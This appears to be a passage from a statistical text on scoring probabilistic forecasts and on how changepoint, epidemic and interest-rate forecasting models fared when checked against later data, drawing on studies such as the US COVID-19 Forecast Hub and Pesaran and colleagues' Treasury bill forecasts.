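A higher log score is better. The score is *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that hospital admissions will pass 100. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of −0.61, while reporting 50% gives −0.69 and reporting 10% gives −0.76.

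One drawback of the log score is that a single outcome with a forecast probability of zero makes it minus infinity. A thin-tailed forecast that assumes no new break gives outcomes after a large break a probability close to zero, so its score is very low.

The *interval score* needs only the ends of an interval. For an interval with stated probability 1 − α, it is

IS_α = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α)(*l* − *y*) · 1[*y* < *l*] + (2/α)(*y* − *u*) · 1[*y* > *u*]

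The interval score is the width of the forecast interval plus, if the outcome falls outside it, a penalty of 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 per unit of distance. If the interval is 80 to 120 and the outcome is 150, the score is 40 + 20 × 30 = 640. An interval of 50 to 200 contains the outcome and scores 150.

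If the outcome is 100, the narrow interval does better, scoring 40 while the wide one still scores 150. Over many forecasts with outcomes of either 100 or 150, the wide interval has the better average score only if 150 occurs more than 18% of the time. The same trade-off applies when comparing a no-new-break forecast with a wider composite forecast, so one large miss is not enough to choose between them.

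Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, trace the idea to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For epidemic forecasts they recommend the *weighted interval score*, which combines *K* intervals with the median *m*:

WIS = [½ |*y* − *m*| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) · IS_αₖ] / (*K* + ½)

If both forecasts have a median of 100 and only the 90% interval is used, the narrow forecast above scores (25 + 32) / 1.5 = 38 when the outcome is 150, and the wide one scores 22. The score is in the units of the data, so a forecaster who gave only the number 100 would score 50, the absolute error. The parts of the sum also show what went wrong. For example, a forecaster who missed the effect of a closure will have large penalties for outcomes below the intervals.

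The US hub used 11 intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 levels. With that many intervals, the WIS closely approximates the *continuous ranked probability score*,

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

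where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than *z*.

The log score and the WIS can rank forecasts differently when they miss badly, which is common after an unforeseen break. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of an outcome that turns out to be 190, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The first has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider tail made 190 slightly less improbable. The second has the better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better, in the figures from Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction*, 2022) because most of its distribution lay closer to 190. If the numbers are hospital beds, a manager planning for the 95th percentile would have prepared 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the WIS suits that manager better. The log score is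 the better choice where a single overconfident forecast would do serious harm.

Neither measure depends on what the forecast is for. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) extends the WIS with a threshold that the user sets for the decision at hand.

### Good averages, bad changepoints

Most weeks contain no changepoint, so average coverage mainly reflects stable periods. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 weekly 95% intervals, six of them just after a changepoint. If the intervals contain 93 of the 94 outcomes in stable weeks and two of the six just after a changepoint, average coverage is 95%, but coverage just after a changepoint is 33%.

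Errors can also cancel. Rossi regresses forecast errors on the forecasts,

*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ = *a* + *b* *ŷ*ₜ + *u*ₜ

where both *a* and *b* should be zero. Over several decades of Federal Reserve inflation forecasts, this test gave no sign of a problem (p = 0.81), although the forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. Rossi and Sekhposyan's *fluctuation rationality test* repeats the regression in a moving window and compares the largest test statistic with a critical value that allows for the repetition. It rejected the same forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi developed a similar moving-window test for comparing two models, and another for a single, sudden reversal in which of them is better.

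Rossi advises testing the forecasts instead of looking for breaks in a model's parameters, because forecast accuracy can change without a break, and vice versa. Suppose *y* = β*x* + ε, with *x* varying around zero, and a forecaster who ignores *x* always predicts zero. The expected squared error is β² times the variance of *x*, plus the variance of ε. If β doubles while the variance of *x* falls to a quarter, the forecasts are as accurate as before despite the break. If β stays the same and *x* becomes more variable, the forecasts get worse.

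Scoring only the forecasts made around changepoints is misleading, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why. In its simulation, one forecaster knows the true mean of each outcome and another always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true mean | 0.67 | 2.12 |
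| Always adds 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Scoring forecasts only after a disaster favors a forecaster who always predicts one. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that merely sorting forecasts by their outcomes introduces a bias. Cramer and colleagues warn that, similarly, a model that regularly predicts sharp turns would do well if scored only at changepoints.

Analysts can safely select periods by something the forecaster knew at the time, such as the announced date of a closure. They can also keep every forecast and emphasize the range of values that matters by multiplying the CRPS integrand by a weight *w*(*z*). For a hospital, *w*(*z*) might be 1 above its capacity and 0 below. In the simulation, such a weight restored the correct ranking, with scores of 0.018 for the good forecaster and 0.575 for the other.

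### Sixty errors from one break

Suppose a forecaster predicts an interest rate for each of the next 60 months. In the second month the central bank unexpectedly changes course, and the rate stays two points below the forecast for five years. The forecaster now has about sixty errors with one cause. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *n* errors is only as informative as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

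independent ones. For 60 errors this is 8.7 if ρ is 0.1, 2.0 if ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 if ρ is 0.9.

Economists usually compare two forecasting methods with the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which divides the difference in average scores by its standard error. For forecasts *k* steps ahead, a common version estimates the variance of the score difference as

σ̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₖ₋₁)

where γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between score differences *j* periods apart. This adjusts for overlapping forecasts if the series is long compared with *k*. Sixty months of forecasts that each look five years ahead contain too little independent information to estimate the correction.

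Adding places may help less than it seems to. A variant that reaches every state in the same month produces correlated errors across states, and Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension for such dependence. The US hub evaluation covered 556,050 predictions but only four national phases of the pandemic. For a changepoint model, the number of distinct breaks in the test period is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of forecasts.

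### Conditions and reactions

An analyst can score a conditional forecast fairly only if its condition came true. If a forecaster publishes one forecast that assumes schools close on 1 November and another that assumes they stay open, and the government closes them on 15 November, the analyst can't compare either forecast directly with the outcome. The forecaster can rerun the model with the actual date. The rerun is a fair test of the assumed effect if the forecaster had published the model and its priors beforehand, and a much weaker test otherwise.

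A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and the conditions that come true are not a random sample. Suppose a forecaster predicts case counts in ten regions on the condition that schools stay open, and governments close schools wherever cases grow faster than predicted. Only the regions with slower growth can be scored, so even unbiased forecasts will look too high.

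Composite forecasts avoid this problem because they are unconditional. The US hub asked for them, but Cramer and colleagues found that most models assumed a particular course of policy and behaviour. Scores for those models' forecasts mix errors in the model with errors in the assumption.

Policymakers may also respond to the forecast. If a government imposes a closure because a forecast shows full hospitals, the hospitals may not fill, and the forecast will then score badly. Rossi describes a similar problem in economics, where a central bank that removes every predictable movement in inflation leaves only the unpredictable ones. No scoring formula corrects for this. Forecasters can at least record which policies they assumed, so that readers can tell whether an error came from the model or from a change in policy.

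### What a changepoint model has to beat

A score means little without a comparison. Four simple forecasts make good baselines.

A forecast that carries the last value forward, *ŷ*_(*T*+*h*) = *y*_*T*, adapts to a new level at once. The US hub's baseline used the latest weekly deaths as its median and past weekly changes to set its intervals. A short rolling window averages the last few observations, which reduces noise but mixes two regimes until the window contains only observations from after the break. The clinic's weekly counts from the earlier example, which dropped in week 5, show both effects.

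| Forecast | Week 6 (4 cases recorded) | Week 7 (6 cases recorded) | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Average of last four weeks | 9.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Changepoint model | 8.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The last-value forecast is the most accurate here, but two forecasts after one break amount to a single test. In a stable regime averaging 10 cases, its expected RMSE would be 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the four-week average, because it includes all the noise in the latest count. A changepoint model should be nearly as accurate as a long average in stable periods and adapt faster than a rolling window after a break.

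A simple autoregression (the Treasury bill equation with fixed coefficients) is the natural baseline for series that return to an average. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, an extension of this model, as the baseline for disease forecasts. When models forecast different sets of weeks and places, analysts compare each pair on the forecasts both made and take the geometric mean of the score ratios, so that skipping difficult weeks does not improve a model's score.

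The most informative baseline is the same model without simulated future breaks, because the difference in scores measures what those breaks contributed. The baseline will usually score better while a regime lasts because its intervals are narrower, so the comparison is fair only if breaks in the test period were about as frequent as the forecaster expects them to be in future.

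## Epidemic forecasts compared with later data

Most of the epidemic evaluations described here test close relatives of hierarchical changepoint models, in which the transmission rate changes on dates the analysts chose, drifts smoothly, or depends on policies and people's movements. These models usually keep the latest rate for the whole forecast period, so the results show how well forecasts work when they assume no new breaks. None of the evaluations compares a hierarchical changepoint model with and without simulated future breaks, so they give only indirect evidence of what simulating breaks would have added.

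### Transmission that changes on chosen dates

The closest thing to a direct test comes from hospital forecasting in England. *EpiBeds* (Overton, Pellis and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that supplied weekly forecasts of bed demand to the National Health Service. An epidemic model simulates infections, and further equations track patients through wards, intensive care, recovery and death. The transmission rate stays constant between changepoints, whose dates the team chose by hand. Three of the eight dates mark policy changes, such as the lockdown of 24 March 2020, and most of the others mark visible changes of direction in the hospital data. The team usually added one more changepoint three weeks before the last observation, so that the latest rate depended on recent data. The model has no hierarchical layer, and its forecasts assume no further changepoints.

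The team made 14-day forecasts of admissions, occupied beds, intensive care beds and hospital deaths from the 1st and 15th of each month, starting on 1 April 2020 and ending in December. Each forecast used the data available on that date. The 90% intervals contained 77% of the later observations (73% to 80% across the four series), so observations fell outside them more than twice as often as they should have. There was no baseline comparison, so the results do not show whether the model beat a forecast that repeats the latest figures. The team also chose changepoints from visible turns in the data, so the forecasts may have benefited from some hindsight.

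The individual forecasts are more informative than the average. On 1 April, eight days after the lockdown changepoint, the forecast interval included both growth and decline in the epidemic. This was of little use to a hospital manager, but it fairly reflected what eight days of data could show. By 15 April admissions had peaked, but the model could not reconcile the four series and its forecasts were too high. After that, its forecasts were reliable into the summer and captured the rise that followed.

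Patients in September and October were older than earlier patients. Older patients are less likely to enter intensive care and more likely to die, so the forecasts were too high for intensive care beds and too low for deaths. Adding more changepoints in transmission would not have corrected these errors, because the model held constant the quantities that had changed.

The forecast of 1 December missed the trend completely, at least partly because of a changepoint that had already happened. England's second lockdown ended the next day, and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading, but in the team's later fit the reproduction number rose from 0.80 to 1.15 on 18 November. With five days per generation of infections, infections fall by almost half in two weeks at the lower value and rise by almost half at the higher one. Patients in the model reach hospital about ten days after infection,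 so by 1 December the admissions data had barely begun to show the change.

Overton and colleagues note that many of the misses came when an intervention began during the forecast period. Because of the ten-day delay, such an intervention can affect admissions only in the last few days of a 14-day forecast. Unnoticed changes shortly before the forecast date probably also explain some of these misses. When the team knew a policy was about to change, they often submitted extra scenarios with fixed reproduction numbers from the date of the change, but the 77% figure covers only the standard forecasts.

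In *Real-time nowcasting and forecasting of COVID-19 dynamics in England*, Birrell, Blake and colleagues (2021) used a Bayesian model with a known lockdown date. The model divides England into seven regions that share some parameters, and uses Google mobility data to update the contact rates between age groups. The team published forecasts of deaths three weeks ahead but did not score them. Their successive estimates for London still show how unreliable the latest value of a driver can be.

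| Date of analysis | Reproduction number (95% credible interval) | Daily growth rate | New infections per day (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May | 0.40 (0.36 to 0.43) | −0.18 | 24 (10 to 53) |
| 3 June | 0.95 (0.72 to 1.20) | −0.01 | 1,310 (247 to 4,670) |
| 19 June | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.12) | −0.03 | 837 (159 to 3,070) |

The model estimated 24 new infections a day in London on 10 May and, after a revision, 1,310 a day on 3 June. Extending the 10 May estimates would have given less than one a day by 3 June. The government's relaxation of the lockdown, which began on 10 May, cannot explain the difference, because infections would have had to grow by 18% a day for more than three weeks. Most of the difference must come from the model, which the team had revised because its first estimates were too precise. The new version allowed transmission to vary more, and its interval for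 the reproduction number was about seven times as wide.

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) also used a model in which transmission in England could change around policy dates, but they used it to study the interventions' past effects.

### Transmission that drifts

Temfack and Wyse (2026), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*, compared an epidemic model with a smooth transmission rate to a simple autoregression on daily case counts, using data from the 2022 mpox (formerly monkeypox) outbreak in the United States. In the epidemic model, the logarithm of the transmission rate follows a random walk. For each forecast, they held the rate at its last estimated value and ran the model forward for 14 days. The table shows the weighted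 interval score (WIS; lower is better) for six of their nine forecast dates.

| Forecast date | WIS, epidemic model | WIS, autoregression | 95% interval coverage, epidemic model | 95% interval coverage, autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | 269.5 | 251.6 | 43% | 57% |
| 18 August | 121.3 | 94.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 September | 74.5 | 60.3 | 86% | 93% |
| 15 September | 43.9 | 55.5 | 100% | 79% |
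| 13 October | 15.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 79% |
| 24 November | 6.5 | 7.7 | 93% | 57% |

Both methods missed the turn in early August. The autoregression scored better on the first three dates and the epidemic model on the last six. The autoregression's average score over all nine dates was slightly better (59.8 against 63.7) because errors were largest in August, when there were the most cases. The epidemic model had better average coverage (91% against 78%), although its coverage was only 43% at the turning point.

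Temfack and Wyse attribute the epidemic model's poor results near the peak to its fixed transmission rate. Simulated breaks would have widened the 4 August interval, which was much too narrow. They would also have worsened the score on the six dates when the intervals already contained every observation, by widening those intervals too. The test used revised data, so both methods would probably have done worse in real time.

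*Real-time estimation and forecasting of COVID-19 cases and hospitalizations* (Aravamuthan, Mandujano Reyes and colleagues, 2023) forecasts COVID-19 in seven regions of Wisconsin during the surge of autumn 2020. In its model, the reproduction number follows a smooth curve fitted to the last 28 days and then stays constant for a week. The 90% intervals for cases seven days ahead contained 98.6% of the later values, which suggests they were far too wide.

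The team compared each forecast with the model's own median estimate for the same day, made with 14 more days of data, rather than with reported case counts. High coverage is easier to reach this way because the estimates are smoother than the counts and come from the same model as the forecasts. The intervals might have been about right, or even too narrow, for the reported counts.

For hospital admissions, the team did compare its forecasts with observed values. The 90% intervals contained 90.5% of these values one day ahead and 84.7% seven days ahead. At seven days, the 20% intervals contained 56%, so they were too wide, while the 90% intervals were too narrow. The admissions model was a separate regression with a smooth trend and a weekday effect, so these results provide little evidence about the transmission model.

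*Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* assesses weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths made for 81 countries between March and November 2020. The forecasts combined recent estimates of transmissibility, without changepoints or intervention dates. Their 50% intervals contained 56.3% of observations one week ahead and 45.6% four weeks ahead. These are good results, but deaths are easier to forecast than cases. Deaths from COVID-19 occur about three weeks after infection, so a change in transmission today has little effect on deaths until the last week of a four-week forecast. Coverage of a 50% interval also doesn't test the forecast's tails, where the outcome would fall after most large breaks.

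A forecaster who uses a smooth transmission rate must still decide how to extend it into the future. Albani, Albani and colleagues (2022), in *Nowcasting and forecasting COVID-19 waves*, tried several rules for doing this in New York City, Chicago, the state of São Paulo and British Columbia. They found all the rules accurate over 15 days. One rule predicted the size of four waves in New York, but they had tried several on the same data.

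### Policies and movement as predictors

A model can also tie transmission directly to things that forecasters observe. EpiRegress, which Jin, Dickens and colleagues (2022), in *EpiRegress*, applied to New South Wales, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, explains the reproduction number by a regression:

log *R*ₜ = α + Σᵢ βᵢ *x*ᵢ,ₜ

The predictors *x*ᵢ include school closures and other policies, Google mobility data, the vaccination rate and the share of cases due to the Delta variant. Each coefficient has a Laplace prior, which Prophet also uses for changes in slope. A new policy makes *R* jump on a known date, so the model resembles one with known intervention dates, but it does not estimate any changepoints.

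The team refitted the model to a moving 90-day window and predicted local cases one to seven days ahead, from February to September 2021. Coverage of the 95% intervals was close to 95% at every horizon and fell only slightly by day seven.

Jin and colleagues describe this as accuracy in *nowcasting*, the estimation of current conditions. The predictions used recorded values of the predictors, whereas a real forecast would also have to predict next week's policies and mobility. Google also published its mobility data with a lag. Long periods with few or no cases also made good coverage easier to achieve. New Zealand had no local cases for 148 days in a row, and any prediction interval that starts at zero contains the count for each of those days.

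The fitted coefficients also cannot show the effect of a planned policy. In New Zealand, one step towards stricter mask rules was associated with a 78% fall in *R*, which no mask rule could plausibly achieve alone. The country tightened several rules together in August 2021, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Jin and colleagues warn that their method is unlikely to reveal the impact of specific policies. A forecaster could still use the method if the next package of measures resembled earlier ones.

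### Growth curves that end by themselves

Some models have no transmission rate. For the 2022 mpox outbreak, Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks*, described cumulative cases *C* by

d*C*/d*t* = *r* *C*^*p* (1 − *C*/*K*)

where *r* sets the speed of growth, *p* (between 0 and 1) allows growth slower than exponential, and *K* is the final size of the outbreak. New cases fall to zero as *C* approaches *K*, so the equation always produces a decline, even if no intervention takes place. A second curve can start once the first has passed a threshold, which gives the model something like a changepoint.

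Bedi and colleagues use the same growth curve in their Bayesian changepoint model, but Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted their curves by least squares and measured uncertainty by refitting them to simulated data. Bleichrodt and colleagues' results therefore show how this kind of curve behaves in real forecasts, but not how well a Bayesian version with estimated changepoints would forecast.

The team made forecasts up to four weeks ahead for the world and seven countries, and scored eight successive weekly forecasts for each place. The table compares the 95% interval coverage of the best-fitting model with that of an equal-weight average of the two best.

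| Place | Best-fitting model | Average of two models |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 100% | 97% |
| England | 91% | 91% |
| Brazil | 69% | 75% |
| United States, data from Our World in Data | 72% | 94% |
| United States, data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | 56% | 75% |

The team also tried weights based on how well each model fitted past data. The results were identical to those of the best-fitting model, because it received nearly all the weight. Bayesian model averaging can also put nearly all the weight on one model, and other models then do little to offset its errors. Equal weights did not always improve the overall score. For the United States, they lowered the average WIS from 1,021 to 709 on one data set but raised it from 893 to 1,028 on the other.

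Bleichrodt and colleagues' early forecasts for Canada, France, England and Germany, made near the peak, had coverage of only 25% to 75%, while those made once cases were declining reached 100%. Temfack and Wyse's test showed the same pattern. Each country's coverage figure rests on only 32 weekly observations from one outbreak. The study compared its models with each other but not with a simple baseline.

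### Rising, peaking and falling in the United States

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub offers many more forecasts and a common baseline, which carries the latest weekly figure forward. Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the baseline, on deaths one to four weeks ahead. Two of the most accurate were UMass-MechBayes, a Bayesian epidemic model whose transmission rate drifts, and Karlen-pypm, which describes an epidemic as long periods of constant transmission.

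| Forecast | WIS relative to baseline | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

The model in which transmission drifts and the model in which it is constant within each period did about equally well. This is encouraging for piecewise-constant transmission, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of using steps rather than drift. Neither is a hierarchical changepoint model. The ensemble, which combined all eligible submissions, had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only forecast to beat it in every location.

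Averages again obscure how forecasts performed in difficult periods. Cramer and colleagues examined four waves in selected states and found that forecasts were generally too low when deaths were rising and too high when deaths were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the observations in North Dakota and Florida. They contained at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

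A few teams forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. For the two that covered all 50 states at that horizon, the average weighted interval score was about three to four times its one-week value. The largest part of the increase came from outcomes above the forecast intervals, so the models had underestimated the chance that deaths would rise. A composite forecast is meant to include that possibility, but it would need upward as well as downward breaks to do so.

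Cases were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million national, state and county forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. Some teams' 95% intervals contained as few as 23% of the observations. Coverage fell below 50% as cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves.

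Lopez and colleagues then used the estimated reproduction number to sort the weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Most models scored worst while cases were rising and next worst while they were falling. In both phases, the driver had shifted and cases were changing fast. Peaks and lows were easier to forecast. Although a peak is a turning point, cases change little around it, so a nearly flat forecast does well there.

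The direction of the forecasts lagged similarly. Teams most often predicted a rise with confidence when cases were at their peak. While cases were rising, teams often predicted growth, but less than occurred. The CDC published its last case forecasts in December 2021, and counts in most places then fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

The baseline forecast is centred on no change, which is wrong during rapid growth or decline, yet it beat most teams in both phases. Lopez and colleagues explain that it did so only because its intervals were wider. Their width comes from past weekly changes, including those in earlier waves. Simulating breaks from a shared distribution of past shifts would also use past changes to widen the intervals, and would make their shape depend on those shifts. The hub evaluation did not test this approach, but its results suggest that it would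 have helped in growth phases.

The pre-registered study by Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues evaluated 13 teams' forecasts for Germany and Poland over ten weeks in late 2020, while both governments were tightening restrictions. Reported cases later fell in Poland, but in Germany they levelled off and then rose again. Bracher and colleagues concentrated on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because policy changes affect these less than longer-range forecasts. The teams' combined forecasts had relatively good coverage but did not clearly beat every individual model. Because the study covered only ten weeks in two neighbouring countries, it can include only a few changepoints.

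### Whether turning points are predictable

In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues argued that better models would not solve this problem. They used Spanish COVID-19 data to fit a Bayesian epidemic model that included confinement. They could not infer from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or even whether the measures in force were strong enough to produce one. The same happened with error-free artificial data, so poor reporting was not the cause. Slightly different parameter values can fit past data equally well but produce very different forecasts.

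A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose infections are growing at 0.10 a day, and that the growth rate itself falls by *s* each day. Relative to today, infections after *h* days are

e^(0.10*h* − *sh*²/2)

and they peak after 0.10/*s* days. If the forecaster estimates *s* at 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.001, the central date for the peak is 20 days away, but the 95% range runs from 14 to 33 days. Infections at the peak could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.2 times today's level. The forecast for day 7 is still good, with 95% limits only 5% either side of the centre. By day 28 the limits are the central forecast multiplied and divided by 2.2.

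The argument is convincing against anyone who announces the date of a peak weeks ahead, but a probabilistic forecast can instead give the chance of a peak within different periods. In the example, the forecaster can report a 2% chance that the peak comes within 14 days, a 59% chance within 21 and a 92% chance within 28. The forecaster can also allow for the slowdown stopping before infections peak. If there is a 30% chance that the growth rate levels off at 0.02 and infections keep rising, the probability of a peak within 28 days drops to 65%. A hospital can plan with these probabilities. Castro and colleagues accept such forecasts, since they conclude that only the probabilities of different outcomes can be given with confidence.

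Forecasters may still get those probabilities wrong. The hub forecasts were also probabilistic, but their intervals were much too narrow when cases grew fastest. Forecasters who avoid naming a date can still be overconfident about the range of paths.

Turning points may be easier to predict when people reduce their contacts because cases are rising, since a model can include that response. *Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) tests this idea on simulated epidemics, fitting models to the first 50 days and forecasting the next 50. A model with constant transmission predicted that infections would keep rising, because its single rate averaged over the periods before and after people became cautious. The comparison left out a model with a freely varying transmission rate, because that model had no obvious rule for future values.

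Models with a behavioural response include a rule for how transmission changes as people react to the epidemic. But the simulated epidemics were generated with this response, so the test mainly shows how much forecasts worsen when a model omits it. In a real epidemic, the forecaster would have to estimate how strongly people react, and a new variant or a government decision could still change transmission for unrelated reasons.

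### Forecasts that assumed a policy

When a government is about to act, a forecaster can assume that transmission will change and consider only by how much. Before the English lockdown of 23 March 2020, Birrell and colleagues fitted their model to deaths up to 15 March and projected eight weeks ahead, assuming that transmission would fall by 24%, 48% or 64%. They derived these figures by removing school and leisure contacts from contact survey data, because there was no earlier lockdown in England to estimate them from.

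With the 64% cut, London still had an estimated reproduction number of 1.2 (95% credible interval 0.83 to 2.1) and only a 19% chance of a declining epidemic. The team calculated that 95% certainty of a decline would require an 81% cut. In May, they estimated that lockdown had cut transmission in England by 75%, lowering the reproduction number from 2.6 to 0.61.

They describe this as in line with their earlier modelling. It does support their warning that only extreme measures would be enough, but the estimated cut was larger than any in the three scenarios. The model also started from too high a reproduction number, since 1.2 after a 64% cut implies about 3.3 beforehand, well above the later estimate of 2.6. Starting from 2.6, the same cut would have brought the number down to 0.94 and the epidemic would have shrunk slowly. The team would also have predicted a decline if they had kept 3.3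 but assumed the 75% cut, which gives 0.83. The projection of continued growth therefore depended on both errors. The team gave no probabilities for the different cuts, and the three German scenarios of April 2020 had none either.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made conditional forecasts on a much larger scale. Several teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths months ahead under shared assumptions, such as those about vaccination and restrictions. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assessed nearly 1.8 million of these projections in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*. When the assumptions stayed close to reality, the combined projections had coverage near the stated level and were more reliable than any single model. They did much better than the case forecasts did in growth phases, and at far longer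 horizons. However, the comparison favours the scenarios because it leaves out the periods when their assumptions had failed.

The assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before an unanticipated variant made them obsolete. A composite forecast for the same months would have had to include the probability of such a variant and the size of its effect, both estimated from only a handful of earlier variants.

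## Economic and business forecasts compared with later data

Pesaran and colleagues forecast the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills using a hierarchical changepoint model with and without simulated future breaks. None of the epidemic evaluations made this comparison. Other economists have tested similar models on dozens of series.

### Treasury bill rates from 1998 to 2002

The monthly data begin in July 1947 because US interest rates had long been fixed before then. Using data through December 1997, the model found six breaks, in November 1957, July 1960, September 1966, October 1979, October 1982 and July 1989. The team made one set of forecasts, covering each of the 60 months after December 1997.

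| Forecast | Root mean squared error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One model fitted to all the data | 2.06 |
| Same model, with older data discounted by 5% a month | 2.04 |
| Same model, fitted to the last five years | 2.00 |
| Latest regime, no new break | 1.58 |
| Composite forecast | 1.36 |

The composite forecast's error was 0.70 points lower than that of the full-sample model. Restricting the estimates to the latest regime accounts for 0.48 points of this reduction, and simulating new breaks accounts for the other 0.22. The five-year window did badly even though it lay entirely inside the latest regime and so did not mix data from different regimes. It used only 60 of the regime's roughly 100 months of data.

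The team also checked how often the actual rate fell outside the central 90% of each forecast distribution. A well-calibrated forecast would miss about six times in 60 months. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Forecast | Misses, 1998–2000 (36 months) | Misses, 2001–2002 (24 months) | All 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new break | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Composite | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Treasury bill rates fell from nearly 6% at the end of 2000 to 1.2% two years later. The actual rate was outside the no-new-break forecast's interval in two-thirds of the months in those two years, but never outside the composite forecast's interval. In the three years before the fall, however, the rate was outside the composite interval twice as often as it was outside the no-new-break interval. This is surprising because simulated breaks normally widen an interval, and Pesaran and colleagues do not discuss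 it.

Where the composite forecast was centred may explain both results. The coefficients estimated for the latest regime pull the rate towards about 4.2%, while the central values of the shared distribution imply a long-run rate of roughly 3.4%. Simulated breaks therefore probably lowered the composite forecast, which would have made it less accurate in 2000, when rates climbed to about 6%, and more accurate when they fell afterwards. If rates had risen after 2000, the composite forecast might well have come out worse in the comparison.

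The test is weak evidence that simulating breaks improves forecasts in general. All 60 forecasts start from the same month and most of the large errors come from the same fall in rates, so they amount to little more than one independent result. The team also reported 2001 and 2002 separately because they had already seen signs of a break at the end of 2000, and choosing a period by its outcome favours the forecast that allows for breaks.

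These figures come from the 2004 working paper. According to its summary, the method beats alternatives that ignore breaks, "particularly at long horizons". In the 2006 published version, Pesaran and colleagues report that it forecasts better than "a range of alternative methods".

Later work on the same interest rate has concentrated on volatility. In the 2004 model, the noise level changes only at breaks. This captured most of the tendency of volatile months to follow one another. Past squared errors explained 16% of the variation in current ones before the team adjusted for each regime's noise level, and 2% afterwards. Li and Yang (2025), in *An Infinite Hidden Markov Model with GARCH for Short-Term Interest Rates*, let volatility change between regimes and also persist from month to month within them. Their forecast distributions were more accurate than those of existing benchmark models.

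### Thirty-nine variables instead of one

Bauwens and colleagues ran a much broader test on US data from 1959 to 2011, using quarterly series for 39 variables and monthly series for 21 of the same variables. The first forecasts start at the end of 1979. The team then added one observation at a time, each time refitting every model and forecasting up to a year ahead.

The comparison included ten versions of models with changing parameters. Four were changepoint models with a shared distribution, based on those of Pesaran and colleagues and of Koop and Potter. Four were based on work by Giordani and Kohn, in which the parameters change by a random amount in some periods and stay the same in others. The other two were drift models. They were compared with seven models without a break process for the quarterly data and nine for the monthly data, mostly autoregressions fitted to rolling windows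 or to all past data.

| Data and horizon | Series where a break model had the lowest squared error | Series where a break model had the best log score |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one quarter | 85% | About 20% |
| Quarterly, four quarters | 77% | About 20% |
| Monthly, one month | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, twelve months | 67% | 0% |

The first column makes the break models look better than they were. Ten of the 17 models compared on quarterly data were break models, so if all the models were equally good, one of the ten would give the best forecast 59% of the time by chance. For monthly data, the share expected by chance is 53%, not far below the 67% observed. The four changepoint models with a shared distribution gave the best forecast for 28% of the quarterly series one quarter ahead and 21% four quarters ahead, compared with 24% expected by chance.

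The gains were also small. On average, the best break model's root mean squared error was 1.3% lower than the best competitor's one quarter ahead and 1.9% lower four quarters ahead, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gains were larger for a few series at four quarters, including 11% for the yield on top-rated corporate bonds, 8% for the GDP price index and 7% for consumer prices. For US exports one quarter ahead, a ten-year rolling window was 5% better than any break model.

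For the quarterly Treasury bill rate, the best break model had an advantage of 3% one quarter ahead and 5% a year ahead. In the other study's single test, from December 1997, the composite forecast beat the no-new-break forecast by about 13% and the five-year window by 32%. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies differ in horizon and number of starting dates. For interest rate forecasts a year ahead, the gain is likely to be closer to the 3% and 5% figures.

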